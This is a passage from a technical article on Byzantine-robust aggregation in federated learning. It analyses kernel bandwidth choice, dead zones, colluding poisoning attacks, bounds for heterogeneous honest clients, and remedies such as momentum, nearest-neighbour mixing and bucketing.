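Below that value, the kernel starts to favour attackers that stay closer to the centre than honest clients do. ALIE, which shifts every coordinate by a fraction of its standard deviation, places its updates at $0.67r$ when 6 of 20 clients are Byzantine. With $h=0.71r$, each of these updates gets 1.7 times the weight of an honest one. Together they hold 43% of the weight and shift the aggregate by $0.29r$, compared with 30% and $0.20r$ under a plain average. Narrowing the kernel therefore improves protection against attacks that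 send updates far from the centre but makes ALIE more effective.

### What the kernel costs when nobody attacks

Even with no attackers, unequal weights make the aggregate noisier than the mean. Li and colleagues give the formula from which the cost follows, the *influence function* of the γ-mean. It measures how far an estimate moves, per unit of contamination, when a tiny fraction of the data sits at a point $u$. For the plain mean it is $u-\mu$, which has no limit. For the γ-mean with updates that follow the Gaussian working model, it is

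$$\mathrm{IF}(u) = (1+\gamma)^{\frac{p+2}{2}}\exp\left(-\frac{\gamma}{2}(u-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(u-\mu)\right)(u-\mu),$$

where $p$ is the number of parameters. The last two factors are the pull from before, with its peak at a distance of $1/\sqrt\gamma = h$ when $\Sigma$ is the identity. The factor in front corrects for the fact that honest updates also have weights below 1: their average weight is $(1+\gamma)^{-p/2}$.

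With many clients, the variance of an estimate is the average squared influence divided by the number of clients. For standard Gaussian updates (mean zero, variance 1 in each parameter, no correlation), the average needed for parameter $j$ is

$$E\left[e^{-\gamma\lVert u\rVert^2}u_j^2\right] = (1+2\gamma)^{-\frac{p+2}{2}}.$$

Multiplying by the square of the leading factor gives the variance of the γ-mean relative to that of the plain mean:

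$$\left[\frac{(1+\gamma)^2}{1+2\gamma}\right]^{\frac{p+2}{2}} = \left[1+\frac{\gamma^2}{1+2\gamma}\right]^{\frac{p+2}{2}}.$$

The bracketed term is only slightly above 1 when $\gamma$ is small, but its exponent grows with the number of parameters. At $p=20$, the ratio is $1.0083^{11} \approx 1.10$ for $\gamma = 2/p = 0.1$ and $1.125^{11} \approx 3.65$ for $\gamma=0.5$. The wider kernel ($\gamma=0.1$) wastes about a tenth of the honest clients' work, and the narrower one ($\gamma=0.5$) wastes nearly three quarters.

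This is because honest updates lie farther from their mean as parameters are added. Their squared distance from it averages $p$, so at $p=20$ values of 15 and 25 are both ordinary. With $\gamma=0.1$, a client at 15 gets 1.6 times the weight of a client at 25. With $\gamma=0.5$, it gets 12 times the weight, and a few clients near the mean determine the result. $\gamma$ therefore has to shrink as $p$ grows. Setting $\gamma=c/p$ keeps the bandwidth $h = r/\sqrt c$ proportional to the typical honest distance $r$.

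| Parameters $p$ | Relative variance at $\gamma=0.5$ | Relative variance at $\gamma=2/p$ | $\gamma$ that costs 5% | The same as a bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.65 | 1.10 | 0.071 | $0.84r$ |
| 100 | 406 | 1.02 | 0.032 | $0.56r$ |
| 1,000 | About $4\times10^{25}$ | 1.002 | 0.010 | $0.32r$ |

The formula assumes an unlimited number of clients, so its huge values are not literal predictions. With $n$ clients, the worst case is roughly that the server follows a single client's update, which has $n$ times the variance of the mean of all $n$ updates.

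For models with thousands of parameters, this formula alone is a poor basis for choosing $h$. The last column allows a kernel much narrower than the honest distance only because the distances of standard Gaussian updates become almost identical in high dimensions, so that even a narrow kernel weights the clients nearly equally. Updates from real clients vary more in distance, and a bandwidth of $0.32r$ also gives ALIE a large advantage.

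### What the γ-mean experiments tested

Li and colleagues measured the effect of $\gamma$ in a simulation with 200 clients, 10% of them Byzantine, and up to 1,000 parameters. They set $\gamma=c/p$ with $c$ from 0.5 to 4. The bias was negligible throughout, and the variance rose with $c$, as the formula predicts. For Gaussian updates without an attack, the formula gives 36% extra variance at $c=4$ with 20 parameters, but only 0.8% with 1,000.

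The negligible bias is weak evidence that the rule resists attacks, however, because the experiment shifted the Byzantine updates by 100 in every parameter. This put them $100\sqrt p$ from the honest mean, a hundred times the typical honest distance. Even the widest kernel tested, at $c=0.5$, gave them a weight of about $e^{-2500}$. The experiment therefore measured how much accuracy is lost with a narrow kernel, but could not show how vulnerable a wide kernel is to attack.

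Another of their simulations held $\gamma$ at $2/p$ and raised the Byzantine share from zero to one half. The γ-mean had the lowest error of the five rules compared. With Gaussian updates and no attack, the mean, the geometric median and the γ-mean had almost the same error. This weakens one of Li and colleagues' arguments for the γ-mean, that the geometric median loses too much accuracy. The argument is stronger for updates with heavier tails than a Gaussian, for which the γ-mean was the most accurate of the five even without an attack.

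For neural networks, Li and colleagues abandoned $\gamma=c/p$ and used $\gamma=0.5$, a value they did not derive. They explain that the right $\gamma$ depends in a complicated way on the number of parameters, the size of the gradients and the learning rate. They say that they do not yet fully understand this relationship and that a procedure for choosing $\gamma$ from the data is still needed.

In units of distance, $\gamma=0.5$ is a bandwidth of 1.41. This matches the $2/p$ rule if honest updates lie about 2 from their mean, and is too wide or too narrow otherwise. Testing against this attack could not show whether the bandwidth was right. The MNIST network had 931,080 parameters, so the Byzantine clients' random numbers, centred on 5, formed a vector about 4,900 long. Even a bandwidth of 1,000 would have given that vector a weight of only 0.000006, so almost any bandwidth that did not discard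 the honest clients would have passed this test.

### Estimating the scale from the updates

Statisticians have studied how to choose $\gamma$ for robust estimation in general. *On default priors for robust Bayesian estimation with divergences* (2020) reports that no optimal choice is known and suggests deciding how much accuracy to give up on clean data, then solving for $\gamma$. By that standard, it rejects an earlier recommendation of $\gamma=1$ for estimating a normal mean and variance. In the formula above, $\gamma=1$ multiplies the variance of the estimated mean by 1.54 with one parameter and by 24 with twenty.

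Other methods let the data decide. *Robust Estimation in Generalised Linear Models* (2014) points to proposals by Hong and Kim (2001) and by Warwick and Jones (2005). Warwick and Jones estimate the mean squared error for each candidate value, using a robust pilot estimate to judge the bias, and keep the value with the smallest total. *On Selection Criteria for the Tuning Parameter in Robust Divergence* (2021) instead computes a score from the fitted density $f$ and its derivatives. For a normal model with variance $\sigma^2$ and the density power divergence, a close relative of the γ-divergence, the score simplifies to

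$$H(\gamma) = \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{f_i^\gamma}{\sigma^2}\left[z_i^2\,(2\gamma+f_i^\gamma)-2\right],$$

where $f_i$ is the density at observation $i$ and $z_i$ is its distance from the fitted mean in standard deviations. The statistician picks the $\gamma$ with the lowest score. Remote observations hardly affect it, because their $f_i^\gamma$ is close to zero.

These methods suit a statistician with one dataset and outliers that do not react. A server would have to refit the centre for every candidate $\gamma$ in every round, often with only ten or twenty clients, and an attacker that knows the criterion can choose its updates to influence it. A simpler approach is to measure how far away clients typically are and make $h$ a multiple of that:

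1. Compute the coordinate-wise median of the updates and each update's distance $d_i$ from it.
2. Take the median of these distances, $D$.
3. Set $h=aD$, with $a$ between 1 and 2.
4. Keep $h$ fixed while the centre moves, because the proof that each pass raises the kernel objective assumes a constant bandwidth.
5. Repeat from step 1 in the next round.

In the nine-client example $D$ is 0.4. One pass gives 1.024 with $h=D$ and 1.006 with $h=2D$.

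With $a=1$, a client at the median distance gets a weight of 0.61 and one twice as far away gets 0.14. With $a=2$, these weights rise to 0.88 and 0.61, while an attacker at $5D$ still gets only 0.04. Setting $a=1$ is close to the best choice against informed colluders and suits clients with similar data. When honest clients differ, $a=2$ is a more sensible default, although it lets colluders who make up 20% of clients shift the aggregate by up to about $0.29r$, compared with about $0.20r$ at $a=1$.

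Byzantine clients can influence $D$ only within limits. If they make up 20% of the clients and the centre does not move, $D$ must lie between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the honest distances. At 40%, the range widens to the 17th to 83rd percentiles.

The server can also estimate $r$ from the median absolute deviation (MAD) of each coordinate. For normal data, a MAD has to be multiplied by 1.4826 to match the standard deviation, which gives

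$$\hat r = 1.4826\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \mathrm{MAD}_j^2}.$$

Wang and colleagues set the cut-off of their truncated-quadratic rule with an estimate that omits the constant, so it is only about 45% of the variance when updates are normally distributed and there is no attack. An operator who uses this estimate for a kernel should restore the constant.

The MAD of the distances themselves is a different quantity and is far too small to use as the bandwidth. With 1,000 parameters of unit variance, honest updates lie about 31.6 from their mean, but their distances have a standard deviation of only about 0.7. A kernel with $h=0.7$ would put nearly all the weight on the nearest client. The spread of the distances is useful only for judging how far a distance is from the median distance.

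The estimate needs to be repeated in every round because the scale changes during training. Li and colleagues reduced the learning rate during training but kept $\gamma$ fixed, so their kernel probably became wider relative to the honest updates. If the bandwidth stays at $r$ while the honest spread falls to a tenth of its original size, colluders who make up 20% of clients can shift the aggregate by 1.3 times the new spread instead of 0.2 times. Wang and colleagues blame the same problem for the failures of maximum correntropy aggregation (MCA) in their tests.

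### Adding a dead zone

A Gaussian kernel never treats clients quite equally, even if all of them are honest. A *dead zone* removes this cost by giving full weight to every update within a certain distance. Al-Masri's FedTether combines a dead zone with a scale that the server re-estimates in every round:

1. Compute the coordinate-wise median $m$ of the updates and each update's squared distance from it, $e_i = \lVert u_i-m\rVert^2$.
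2. Compute the MAD of these squared distances, including the factor 1.4826.
3. Set the scale to $s = \max(\mathrm{MAD},\ \rho\cdot\mathrm{median}(e))$, plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
4. Give each update the score $z_i = (e_i-\mathrm{median}(e))/s$.
5. Give it the weight $\exp(-\beta\max(0, z_i-\tau))$, multiply by the client's number of examples, and normalise.
6. Add the weighted average of the updates to the model.

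Al-Masri fixed $\tau=3$, $\rho=0.5$ and $\beta=2$ for all experiments. If no score exceeds $\tau$, every weight in step 5 is 1 and the rule is exactly FedAvg. The geometric median and centred clipping do not revert to FedAvg in this way. Al-Masri argues that the geometric median therefore keeps discounting unusual honest clients, and reports that FedTether matched plain averaging under a stealthy attack.

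Although the weight in step 5 looks like a plain exponential, the score is linear in the squared distance, so this is a Gaussian kernel with a flat top. Outside the dead zone the weight equals

$$\exp\left(-\frac{d_i^2-d_0^2}{2h^2}\right), \qquad d_0^2 = \mathrm{median}(e)+\tau s, \qquad h^2 = \frac{s}{2\beta},$$

where $d_0$ is the edge of the dead zone. In the nine-client example, with equal sample sizes, the median of $e$ is 0.16 and $s$ is 0.237, so the dead zone reaches 0.93 on either side of the median. All five honest updates get full weight, the colluders at 6 have a score of 96 and a weight of about $10^{-81}$, and the aggregate is 1.0 after a single pass.

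The floor in step 3 prevents the scale from collapsing when the honest clients lie at nearly the same distance, which Al-Masri considers a danger when there are few clients. The floor also matters for large models, because their distances cluster. With 1,000 independent Gaussian parameters, the standard deviation of the squared distances is about 4.5% of their average, far below the floor of 50%. The floor then determines both the end of the dead zone, at $\sqrt{1+\tau\rho} = 1.58$ times the median distance $D$, and the bandwidth beyond it, $0.35D$. An update at $1.7D$ gets a weight of 0.21 and one at $2D$ gets 0.0025, so the rule behaves almost like a hard cut-off.

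With the dead zone, being closer than the honest clients no longer earns extra weight, so the ALIE group of 6 out of 20 again shifts the aggregate by $0.20r$, as it does under a plain average. An attacker's best position is now the edge of the dead zone, the greatest distance at which an update still has full weight. Colluders who make up 20% of the clients shift the aggregate by about $0.32D$ from there, compared with $0.20r$ under a well-chosen Gaussian kernel. Al-Masri argues that the harm is limited because an update inside the dead zone is no farther out than an unusual honest client, but this argument covers only a single attacker.

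Attackers working together can also widen the dead zone. In the nine-client example, suppose the fourth attacker sends 2.13 instead of 30, while the other three still send 6. Those three updates get no weight, but they shift the median and inflate the scale enough for the dead zone to reach 2.13. The fourth attacker therefore keeps full weight, and the aggregate is 1.19. Without the other three attackers, its score would be 39 and the rule would discard it. Any bandwidth estimated from the updates can be manipulated in this way to some extent.

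FedTether has an adaptive version that raises $\beta$ when a round looks dangerous:

$$\beta = 0.2 + 3.8\,\sigma\big(1.5\,(\max_i z_i - 3)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Al-Masri found no meaningful difference between the two versions, and the constants help explain why. The value of $\beta$ has no effect unless some score exceeds 3, and the formula then gives at least 2.1. The adaptive $\beta$ therefore varies only between 2.1 and 4 when it matters, compared with a fixed value of 2. The adaptive version also has a disadvantage, because one attacker with a very high score raises $\beta$ to 4 for every client. This lowers the weight of an honest client with a score of 3.5 from 0.37 to 0.14. The fixed version is simpler and, on this evidence, just as good.

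### Colluders at an ordinary distance

Attackers can also stay as close to the mean as honest clients do, and then no bandwidth removes them. Suppose that 100 clients train a model with 1,000 parameters and that honest updates have unit variance in each parameter, so they lie about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$ from their mean. Twenty colluders all send the same vector at a distance of 30 from that mean. This is closer than almost every honest update, so any weight that falls with distance gives them at least as much influence as honest clients. They shift the aggregate by about $0.2\times30 = 6$, while the mean of the 80 honest updates typically misses the true mean by 3.5 by chance. Colluders can also push in the same direction every round, whereas chance errors change direction.

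Starting from the coordinate-wise median makes this worse. If the colluders spread their vector evenly over the parameters, each coordinate of the median moves by 0.32 and the median as a whole by about 10. One kernel pass with $h=31.6$ still leaves the centre about 7.9 from the honest mean, farther than the plain average. FedTether gives every client full weight, so it returns the plain average.

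Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that, in $p$ dimensions, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of outliers placed about $\sqrt p$ away in one direction can shift the mean by an amount of order $\varepsilon\sqrt p$. A server that tried to remove them by distance would also remove many honest points. The coordinate-wise and geometric medians can have errors of the same order. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) uses a distance test only as a first step, called naive pruning, to remove points much farther away than order $\sqrt p$. A kernel rule does much the same thing, but reduces the weight of points gradually with distance instead of removing them at a cutoff.

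This is compatible with a high breakdown point. *Universally Optimal Robustness-Efficiency Tradeoffs for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators* (2026) proves that a broad family of divergence-based estimates of a centre has an asymptotic breakdown point of one half in any number of dimensions. A shift of 6 is finite and so does not count as a breakdown. The accompanying experiment places the contamination at a distance of 100 in every dimension, which is more than three times the honest distance even with 1,000 parameters. (The covariance matrix it prints has negative eigenvalues for three or more parameters and so cannot be a covariance matrix, which leaves the exact set-up unclear.)

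Finding such colluders requires looking at directions as well as distances. Twenty attackers at distance 30 in random directions would largely cancel out and shift the average by only about 1.3. To shift it much further, they have to push in the same direction, which raises the variance of the updates along it. Diakonikolas and Kane compute the direction of greatest variance, the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix. If the variance there is abnormally large, their algorithm removes or down-weights updates that lie far out along it, then checks again.

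In the example, the largest variance in any direction would be about 17 if all 100 clients were honest, but the colluders raise it to nearly 150. The server can compute this variance without forming the full covariance matrix, because the $100\times100$ matrix of inner products between the centred updates, divided by the number of clients, has the same non-zero eigenvalues.

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) applies this approach to federated learning through an aggregation rule called CAF, which needs only an upper limit on the number of Byzantine clients. The bound on CAF's squared error depends on the variance of the honest updates in the direction where it is largest. The corresponding bounds for the median and the trimmed mean depend on the sum of the variances over all directions, which can be up to $p$ times as large, or 1,000 times in the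 example.

The guarantees that Diakonikolas and Kane give for Gaussian-like data require on the order of $p/\varepsilon^2$ samples. Ignoring constants, that is two million clients for 80,000 parameters and 20% attackers, far more than most federations have. The test can still work with fewer clients if the collusion is strong, as the example shows. It is less reliable when clients hold different kinds of data, because a group of honest hospitals with similar patients also raises the variance in one direction.

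## Protecting honest clients whose data differ

A kernel can remove honest clients with rare data along with the attackers, and a small example shows how completely.

### How a narrow kernel removes a minority

Suppose ten honest hospitals train a model with two parameters, one that matters only for adult patients and one that matters only for children. Eight hospitals treat adults and send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2 for the adult parameter and 0 for the child parameter. The other two are children's hospitals, and each sends (0, 1). The plain average of the ten updates is (0.8, 0.2).

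The coordinate-wise median is (0.95, 0), and the median distance from it, $D$, is 0.15, so a bandwidth of $2D$ is 0.3. The children's hospitals lie 1.38 from the median, or 4.6 bandwidths, and each gets a weight of about 0.00003. One pass moves the children's parameter by 0.000007, compared with 0.2 under plain averaging. At that rate, the model would need about 28,000 rounds to match one round of plain averaging on this parameter. A dead zone would not help, because it would end 0.33 from the median and the children's hospitals would still lie outside it.

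The problem may get worse during training. As the model fits adult patients, the adult hospitals' updates shrink and so does their spread. The children's hospitals keep sending the same large correction because the server never applies it. If the server re-estimates the bandwidth in every round, the children's hospitals' weight falls further. A test set made up mostly of adults would hardly show the failure.

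The table compares this case with one where attackers control the same two clients and send (0, −100). The truncated-quadratic rule (TQ) uses a threshold of 0.3, which comes from its own formula with $f=2$, starting from the median.

| Rule | Two children's hospitals | Two attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.80, 0.200) | (0.80, −20) |
| Huber, $\tau=0.3$ | (0.95, 0.053) | (1.00, −0.075) |
| TQ, $\tau=0.3$ | (1.00, 0) | (1.00, 0) |
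| Gaussian kernel, $h=0.3$, one pass | (0.99, 0.000007) | (0.99, 0) |

Huber weighting preserves about a quarter of the children's hospitals' effect on their parameter, but gives attackers at least as much influence. The redescending rules remove both the hospital pair and the attacker pair. The kernel would need a bandwidth of 1.17, nearly eight times $D$, to give the children's hospitals half weight, and attackers at the same distance would also get half weight.

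Excluding clients suspected of poisoning can also leave some labels scarce among those that remain. Parsa and colleagues point out that weighting the remaining clients equally does not correct this imbalance.

*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) builds a profile of honest clients during an initial phase that must be free of attacks. The server groups updates by cosine similarity and fits a Gaussian to the similarity scores of the largest, densest group. It later excludes clients that do not match this profile. However, the children's hospitals would probably fall outside the largest group from the start. If a client's weight stays near zero for many rounds, the operator needs other evidence, such as which patients the hospital treats, to decide whether the client is an attacker.

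### What no aggregation rule can recover

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced $(f,\kappa)$-robustness to measure how well rules cope with such differences. An aggregation rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any $n$ updates and any set $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

$$\lVert F(u_1,\dots,u_n)-\bar u_S\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert u_i-\bar u_S\rVert^2,$$

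where $\bar u_S$ is the mean of the updates in $S$. The condition covers every such set because the server does not know which clients are honest. For the honest set, the right-hand side is $\kappa r^2$, where $r$ is the root-mean-square distance of honest updates from their mean.

Allouah and colleagues prove that $\kappa$ is at least $f/(n-2f)$. Suppose that $n-f$ clients send 0 and $f$ clients send 1. If the clients that sent 0 are the honest ones, their variance is zero, so the rule must return 0. But the server would receive the same numbers if the clients that sent 1 were honest and $f$ of those that sent 0 were attackers. The honest mean would then be $f/(n-f)$, but the rule would still return 0. Dividing the squared error by the honest variance gives $f/(n-2f)$.

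Any rule with this guarantee must therefore ignore a group of $f$ clients whenever all the others send identical updates, even if the group is honest. The guarantee protects the average of the honest updates, and it can still hold when a small group loses all its influence.

A similar limit applies to the trained model. Let $G^2$ be an upper bound on the variance between honest clients' gradients at any model parameters. The error is the squared length of the gradient of the average honest loss, which is zero at an optimum. Wang and colleagues cite a lower bound of $\tfrac14\delta G^2$ on the error that any algorithm can guarantee, where $\delta=f/n$ is the share of Byzantine clients.

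The example with zeros and ones also proves this bound. Give client $i$ the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-x_i)^2$, where $x_i$ is 0 or 1, so that its gradient is $\theta-x_i$. The best model is $\theta=0$ if the ones come from attackers and $\theta=f/(n-f)$ if they come from honest clients. Any model the server chooses is at least half that gap away from one of the two answers. The larger of the two possible honest variances is $f(n-2f)/(n-f)^2$, so setting $G^2$ to this value gives

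$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \frac{f^2}{4(n-f)^2} \;=\; \frac{f}{4(n-2f)}\,G^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\delta}{4}\,G^2 .$$

With 20% Byzantine clients, no rule can guarantee a final gradient shorter than about $0.22G$. Longer training does not lower this bound, and neither does adding clients if the Byzantine share and the differences between clients stay the same. The bound describes the worst case, so an actual attack may do much less harm. It also does not translate directly into test accuracy, because a gradient of the same length can mean a large loss of accuracy in one model and a small loss in another.

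Allouah and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of gradient descent with an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule. The bound is $4\kappa G^2$ plus a term inversely proportional to the number of rounds. They call a rule optimal if $\kappa$ is of order $\delta$, because the upper and lower bounds then differ only by a constant factor. That factor can be large. At a Byzantine share of 10%, the lower bound is $0.025G^2$, while a rule with $\kappa=1$ guarantees only $4G^2$, which is 160 times as large.

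A fixed bound $G^2$ is itself unrealistic for some simple models. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give a least-squares example with two clients whose gradients are $\theta$ and 0. The variance between them is $\theta^2/4$, which has no upper limit. Their alternative lets the variance grow with the gradient of the average honest loss $L$:

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\lVert \nabla L_i-\nabla L\rVert^2 \;\le\; G^2+B^2\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2 .$$

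Under this condition, no algorithm can give a guarantee once the share of Byzantine clients reaches $1/(2+B^2)$. The limit is one third for $B=1$ and one sixth for $B=2$, so an honest majority is not always enough.

Results for particular rules fit this pattern. Zuo, Yan and colleagues (2024) show in *Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning With Adaptivity to Data Heterogeneity* that, with the geometric median, the error bound that remains after long training grows with the differences between clients. It reaches zero only if those differences, the gradient noise and the numerical error in computing the median are all zero. The learned weights of Parsa and colleagues are also subject to the limit. Larger training batches remove the sampling noise from their error bound, but not the terms for differences between clients' losses and gradients.

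### Why a capped pull leaves a bias

Wang and colleagues use $(f,\kappa)$-robustness to argue for TQ over Huber and centred clipping. Huber and centred clipping converge to the same centre, although a server that clips only once per round may not reach it.

At that centre, the pulls of all the updates cancel. Suppose that the honest updates lie within the threshold $\tau$, and that the attackers are far beyond it in a single direction. Each attacker then has a pull of $\tau$. If $b$ is the distance between the centre and the honest mean, the balance is

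$$(1-\delta)\,b=\delta\,\tau .$$

Wang and colleagues set $\tau^2=\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}(b^2+r^2)$. Substituting this gives

$$b^2=\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,r^2 .$$

The bias is $0.35r$ with 10% Byzantine clients, $0.58r$ with 20% and $0.87r$ with 30%. It grows with the Byzantine share and with the differences between honest clients. Wang and colleagues' general formula also covers attackers who push in different directions, whose effects partly cancel. When all attackers push the same way, the formula holds only if their share is at most one third, because above that the threshold also starts to clip honest updates.

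This bias remains even with a better starting point. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, two equal groups of honest clients lie on opposite sides of their mean, and the server starts exactly at that mean. If 20% of clients are attackers who all lie in one direction, the first step moves the centre $0.4r$ away from the mean. The attackers can repeat this every round, so the errors accumulate. Distant attackers have no influence on TQ, so it stays at the mean.

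But $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ equals $f/(n-2f)$, the lowest $\kappa$ that any rule can have, so every rule makes an error as large as Huber's on some set of updates. TQ avoids an error of this size when the distant clients are attackers, but makes one when they are an honest minority.

### What the TQ theorem guarantees

For TQ, Wang and colleagues prove that each pass multiplies the bound on the centre's distance from the honest mean by $\delta+\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}$ and adds a fixed amount. The factor is 0.6 at a Byzantine share of 20% and reaches 1 at 50%, where the guarantee ends. The resulting coefficient is

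$$\kappa=\frac{4\delta}{1-2\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}} .$$

The table compares it with the lower limit and with the coefficients that Allouah and colleagues prove for older rules, including a slightly modified Krum.

| Byzantine share | Lower limit for any rule | TQ | Trimmed mean | Coordinate-wise or geometric median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 1 | 0.84 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 4 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 8 |
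| 30% | 0.75 | 14.4 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| 40% | 2 | 79 | 36 | 36 | 18 |

The theorem alone is not a strong argument for TQ. Wang and colleagues prove the same coefficient for Huber and centred clipping, so the case for TQ over those rules depends on the bias and on experiments. The trimmed mean has a better coefficient than TQ at every share in the table, and both medians do at shares of 30% and above.

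These are only upper bounds on the worst case, so a rule with a larger coefficient may still be more accurate in practice. TQ's coefficient is also larger partly because the proof counts a limited number of passes. With unlimited passes, the same argument gives a quarter of these values, or 1 at 20% and 3.6 at 30%.

The theorem also assumes that the server computes $\tau$ from the true mean and variance of the honest updates, which the server does not know. Wang and colleagues' estimate, based on the median absolute deviation (MAD), worked about as well as the true values in their MNIST tests, but it can fail when only a minority of clients differ. Most of the ten hospitals send 0 for the children's parameter, so its MAD is zero. The estimated variance is 0.0225, while the actual variance is 0.33.

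### A guarantee for Gaussian weights

Wang and colleagues list no coefficient for maximum correntropy aggregation (MCA), and no later proof for Gaussian weights appears to have filled the gap.

A kernel with a fixed bandwidth cannot be $(f,\kappa)$-robust for any $\kappa$. If all $n-f$ honest clients send the same vector, the rule must return exactly that vector, but a Gaussian weight is never zero, so attackers can always shift the result slightly. The bandwidth therefore has to shrink as the honest updates get closer together.

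A bandwidth equal to the median distance $D$ does this, and its guarantee for one pass from the coordinate-wise median $m$ has a short proof. Let $c=2(1-\delta)/(1-2\delta)$.

1. The guarantee for the median places $m$ within $cr$ of the honest mean $\bar u$.
2. At least half of all updates lie at a distance of $D$ or more from $m$, and at least $n/2-f$ of those are honest. The squared distances of the honest updates from $m$ add up to $(n-f)(r^2+\lVert m-\bar u\rVert^2)$. It follows that $D^2\le c(1+c^2)r^2$.
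3. No update has a pull of more than $0.61D$, and at least half of the updates have a weight of 0.61 or more. One pass therefore moves the centre by at most $2D$.

Adding the two distances gives

$$\text{distance from the honest mean}\;\le\;\left(c+2\sqrt{c(1+c^2)}\right)r .$$

At a Byzantine share of 20%, this is about $12r$, or $\kappa\approx143$. The bound is very loose, and its coefficient is much worse than the median's 7.1. It still shows that the error stays finite however far away the attackers place their updates, and that the error is zero when honest clients agree.

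The coefficient does not shrink to zero with the Byzantine share, and a better proof could not change that. Suppose five honest clients send −1, five send +1 and a single attacker sends +1. The median is +1 and the median distance is zero, so the kernel puts all its weight on +1 and ignores the five honest clients that sent −1. The honest clients' mean is 0, and the plain average of all eleven updates is 0.09. Allouah and colleagues use a similar example to show that $\kappa$ for the medians and Krum cannot always fall below one third.

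### Client momentum

One remedy is to make honest updates more alike before the server weights them. With client momentum, client $i$ sends a running average of its gradients $g_i^t$ instead of the latest one:

$$m_i^t=\beta\,m_i^{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,g_i^t .$$

Each gradient is noisy because it is computed from a small random batch of the client's data. If this noise is independent from round to round, momentum multiplies its variance by $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$, which is 1/19 for $\beta=0.9$ and 1/199 for $\beta=0.99$. Honest updates then lie closer together, so the server can use a narrower kernel, which limits how far a malicious update can be from the honest ones without losing most of its weight. Momentum requires no extra communication, but every client has to store another vector with one entry per model parameter. A large $\beta$ also makes updates respond slowly when the right direction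 changes.

Averaging over time does not remove lasting differences between clients' data. In the error bound from *Fixing by Mixing*, the part due to batch noise disappears with enough rounds, but a term of $36\kappa G^2$ remains. A children's hospital that sends (0, 1) on average will still send about (0, 1) with momentum.

Momentum can even reduce that hospital's weight. If the differences between the adult hospitals came entirely from batch noise, $\beta=0.9$ would shrink them by a factor of about 4.4. A bandwidth based on the median distance would shrink with them, and the children's hospitals would then be about 20 bandwidths from the centre instead of 4.6. An operator who introduces momentum should check which clients lose weight, and may need to set a minimum bandwidth.

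### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues proposed nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM) in *Fixing by Mixing* as a step before aggregation. For every update, the server finds the $n-f$ closest updates, including the update itself, and replaces it with their average. It then applies the aggregation rule to the $n$ averages. If the original rule has coefficient $\kappa$, the combination has a coefficient of at most

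$$\kappa'=\frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1) .$$

This is of order $\delta$ even when $\kappa$ is not, so NNM corrects the kernel's theoretical weakness. In the example with five clients at −1 and six at +1, setting $f=1$ gives an average of 0 for each client at −1 and 0.2 for each client at +1. The kernel rule then returns 0.2 instead of 1.

NNM improves the guarantee only when the Byzantine share $\delta$ is small. Wang and colleagues cite the condition $\delta<\kappa/(8+9\kappa)$, where the upper bound is always below one ninth. For the kernel guarantee above, NNM lowers the coefficient from about 71 to 6 at a share of 1%, but doubles it at 20%. In tests, NNM helped at higher shares too. Wang and colleagues found that it stopped helping when the clients' data differed most, because honest clients' neighbourhoods were then likely to include Byzantine updates.

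Mixing only partly helps the children's hospitals. With $f=2$, each adult hospital's average is (1.0, 0). The eight updates nearest to a children's hospital's update come from the two children's hospitals and six adult ones. Their average is (0.71, 0.25), only 0.38 from the new median. If the server keeps the old bandwidth of 0.3, one pass moves the children's parameter by 0.025, an eighth as far as plain averaging would. If the server recalculates the bandwidth after mixing, the median distance is zero and the children's hospitals lose all their weight. Keeping the old bandwidth therefore gives minority clients more influence, but the proof for the combined rule assumes recalculation.

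NNM also requires an estimate of $f$, which removes one of the main advantages of kernel weights. NNM's computation grows with the square of the number of clients, as Krum's does, so it suits a few dozen hospitals better than thousands of phones.

### Bucketing

Bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, takes less computation than comparing every pair of updates. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into groups of $s$, averages each group and passes the averages to the aggregation rule, which then has fewer vectors to process. With groups of two, the variance of honest updates roughly halves on average.

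However, one Byzantine client can control the average of its whole group. If groups have two clients and each attacker is in a different group, the Byzantine share doubles, so a rule that could tolerate just under half the clients being Byzantine can now tolerate just under a quarter. Allouah and colleagues therefore limit the group size to $\lfloor n/2f\rfloor$.

This worst case is common. If five of 20 clients are Byzantine and the server pairs clients at random, all five end up in different pairs in about 52% of rounds. They then control five of the ten averages, and no rule can distinguish the honest half. In one 20-client test by Wang and colleagues, every rule they combined with bucketing failed when more than four clients were Byzantine.

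Random grouping also fails to reduce the differences in some rounds, for instance when similar clients are grouped together, and attackers can do the most damage in those rounds. A children's hospital is usually paired with an adult one, which roughly halves its distance from the centre, but in the example the pair is still about 0.7 away, more than two bandwidths at $h=0.3$. Bucketing is therefore reasonable only if the Byzantine share is well below a quarter and the federation is too large for NNM.

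## Running the rule with private updates, sampled clients and late arrivals

In the procedure so far, the server sees every update, computes the weights itself and waits for all clients to answer. In practice, encryption may hide the updates, the server may sample only some of the clients, and some updates may arrive late.

### The cost of a round

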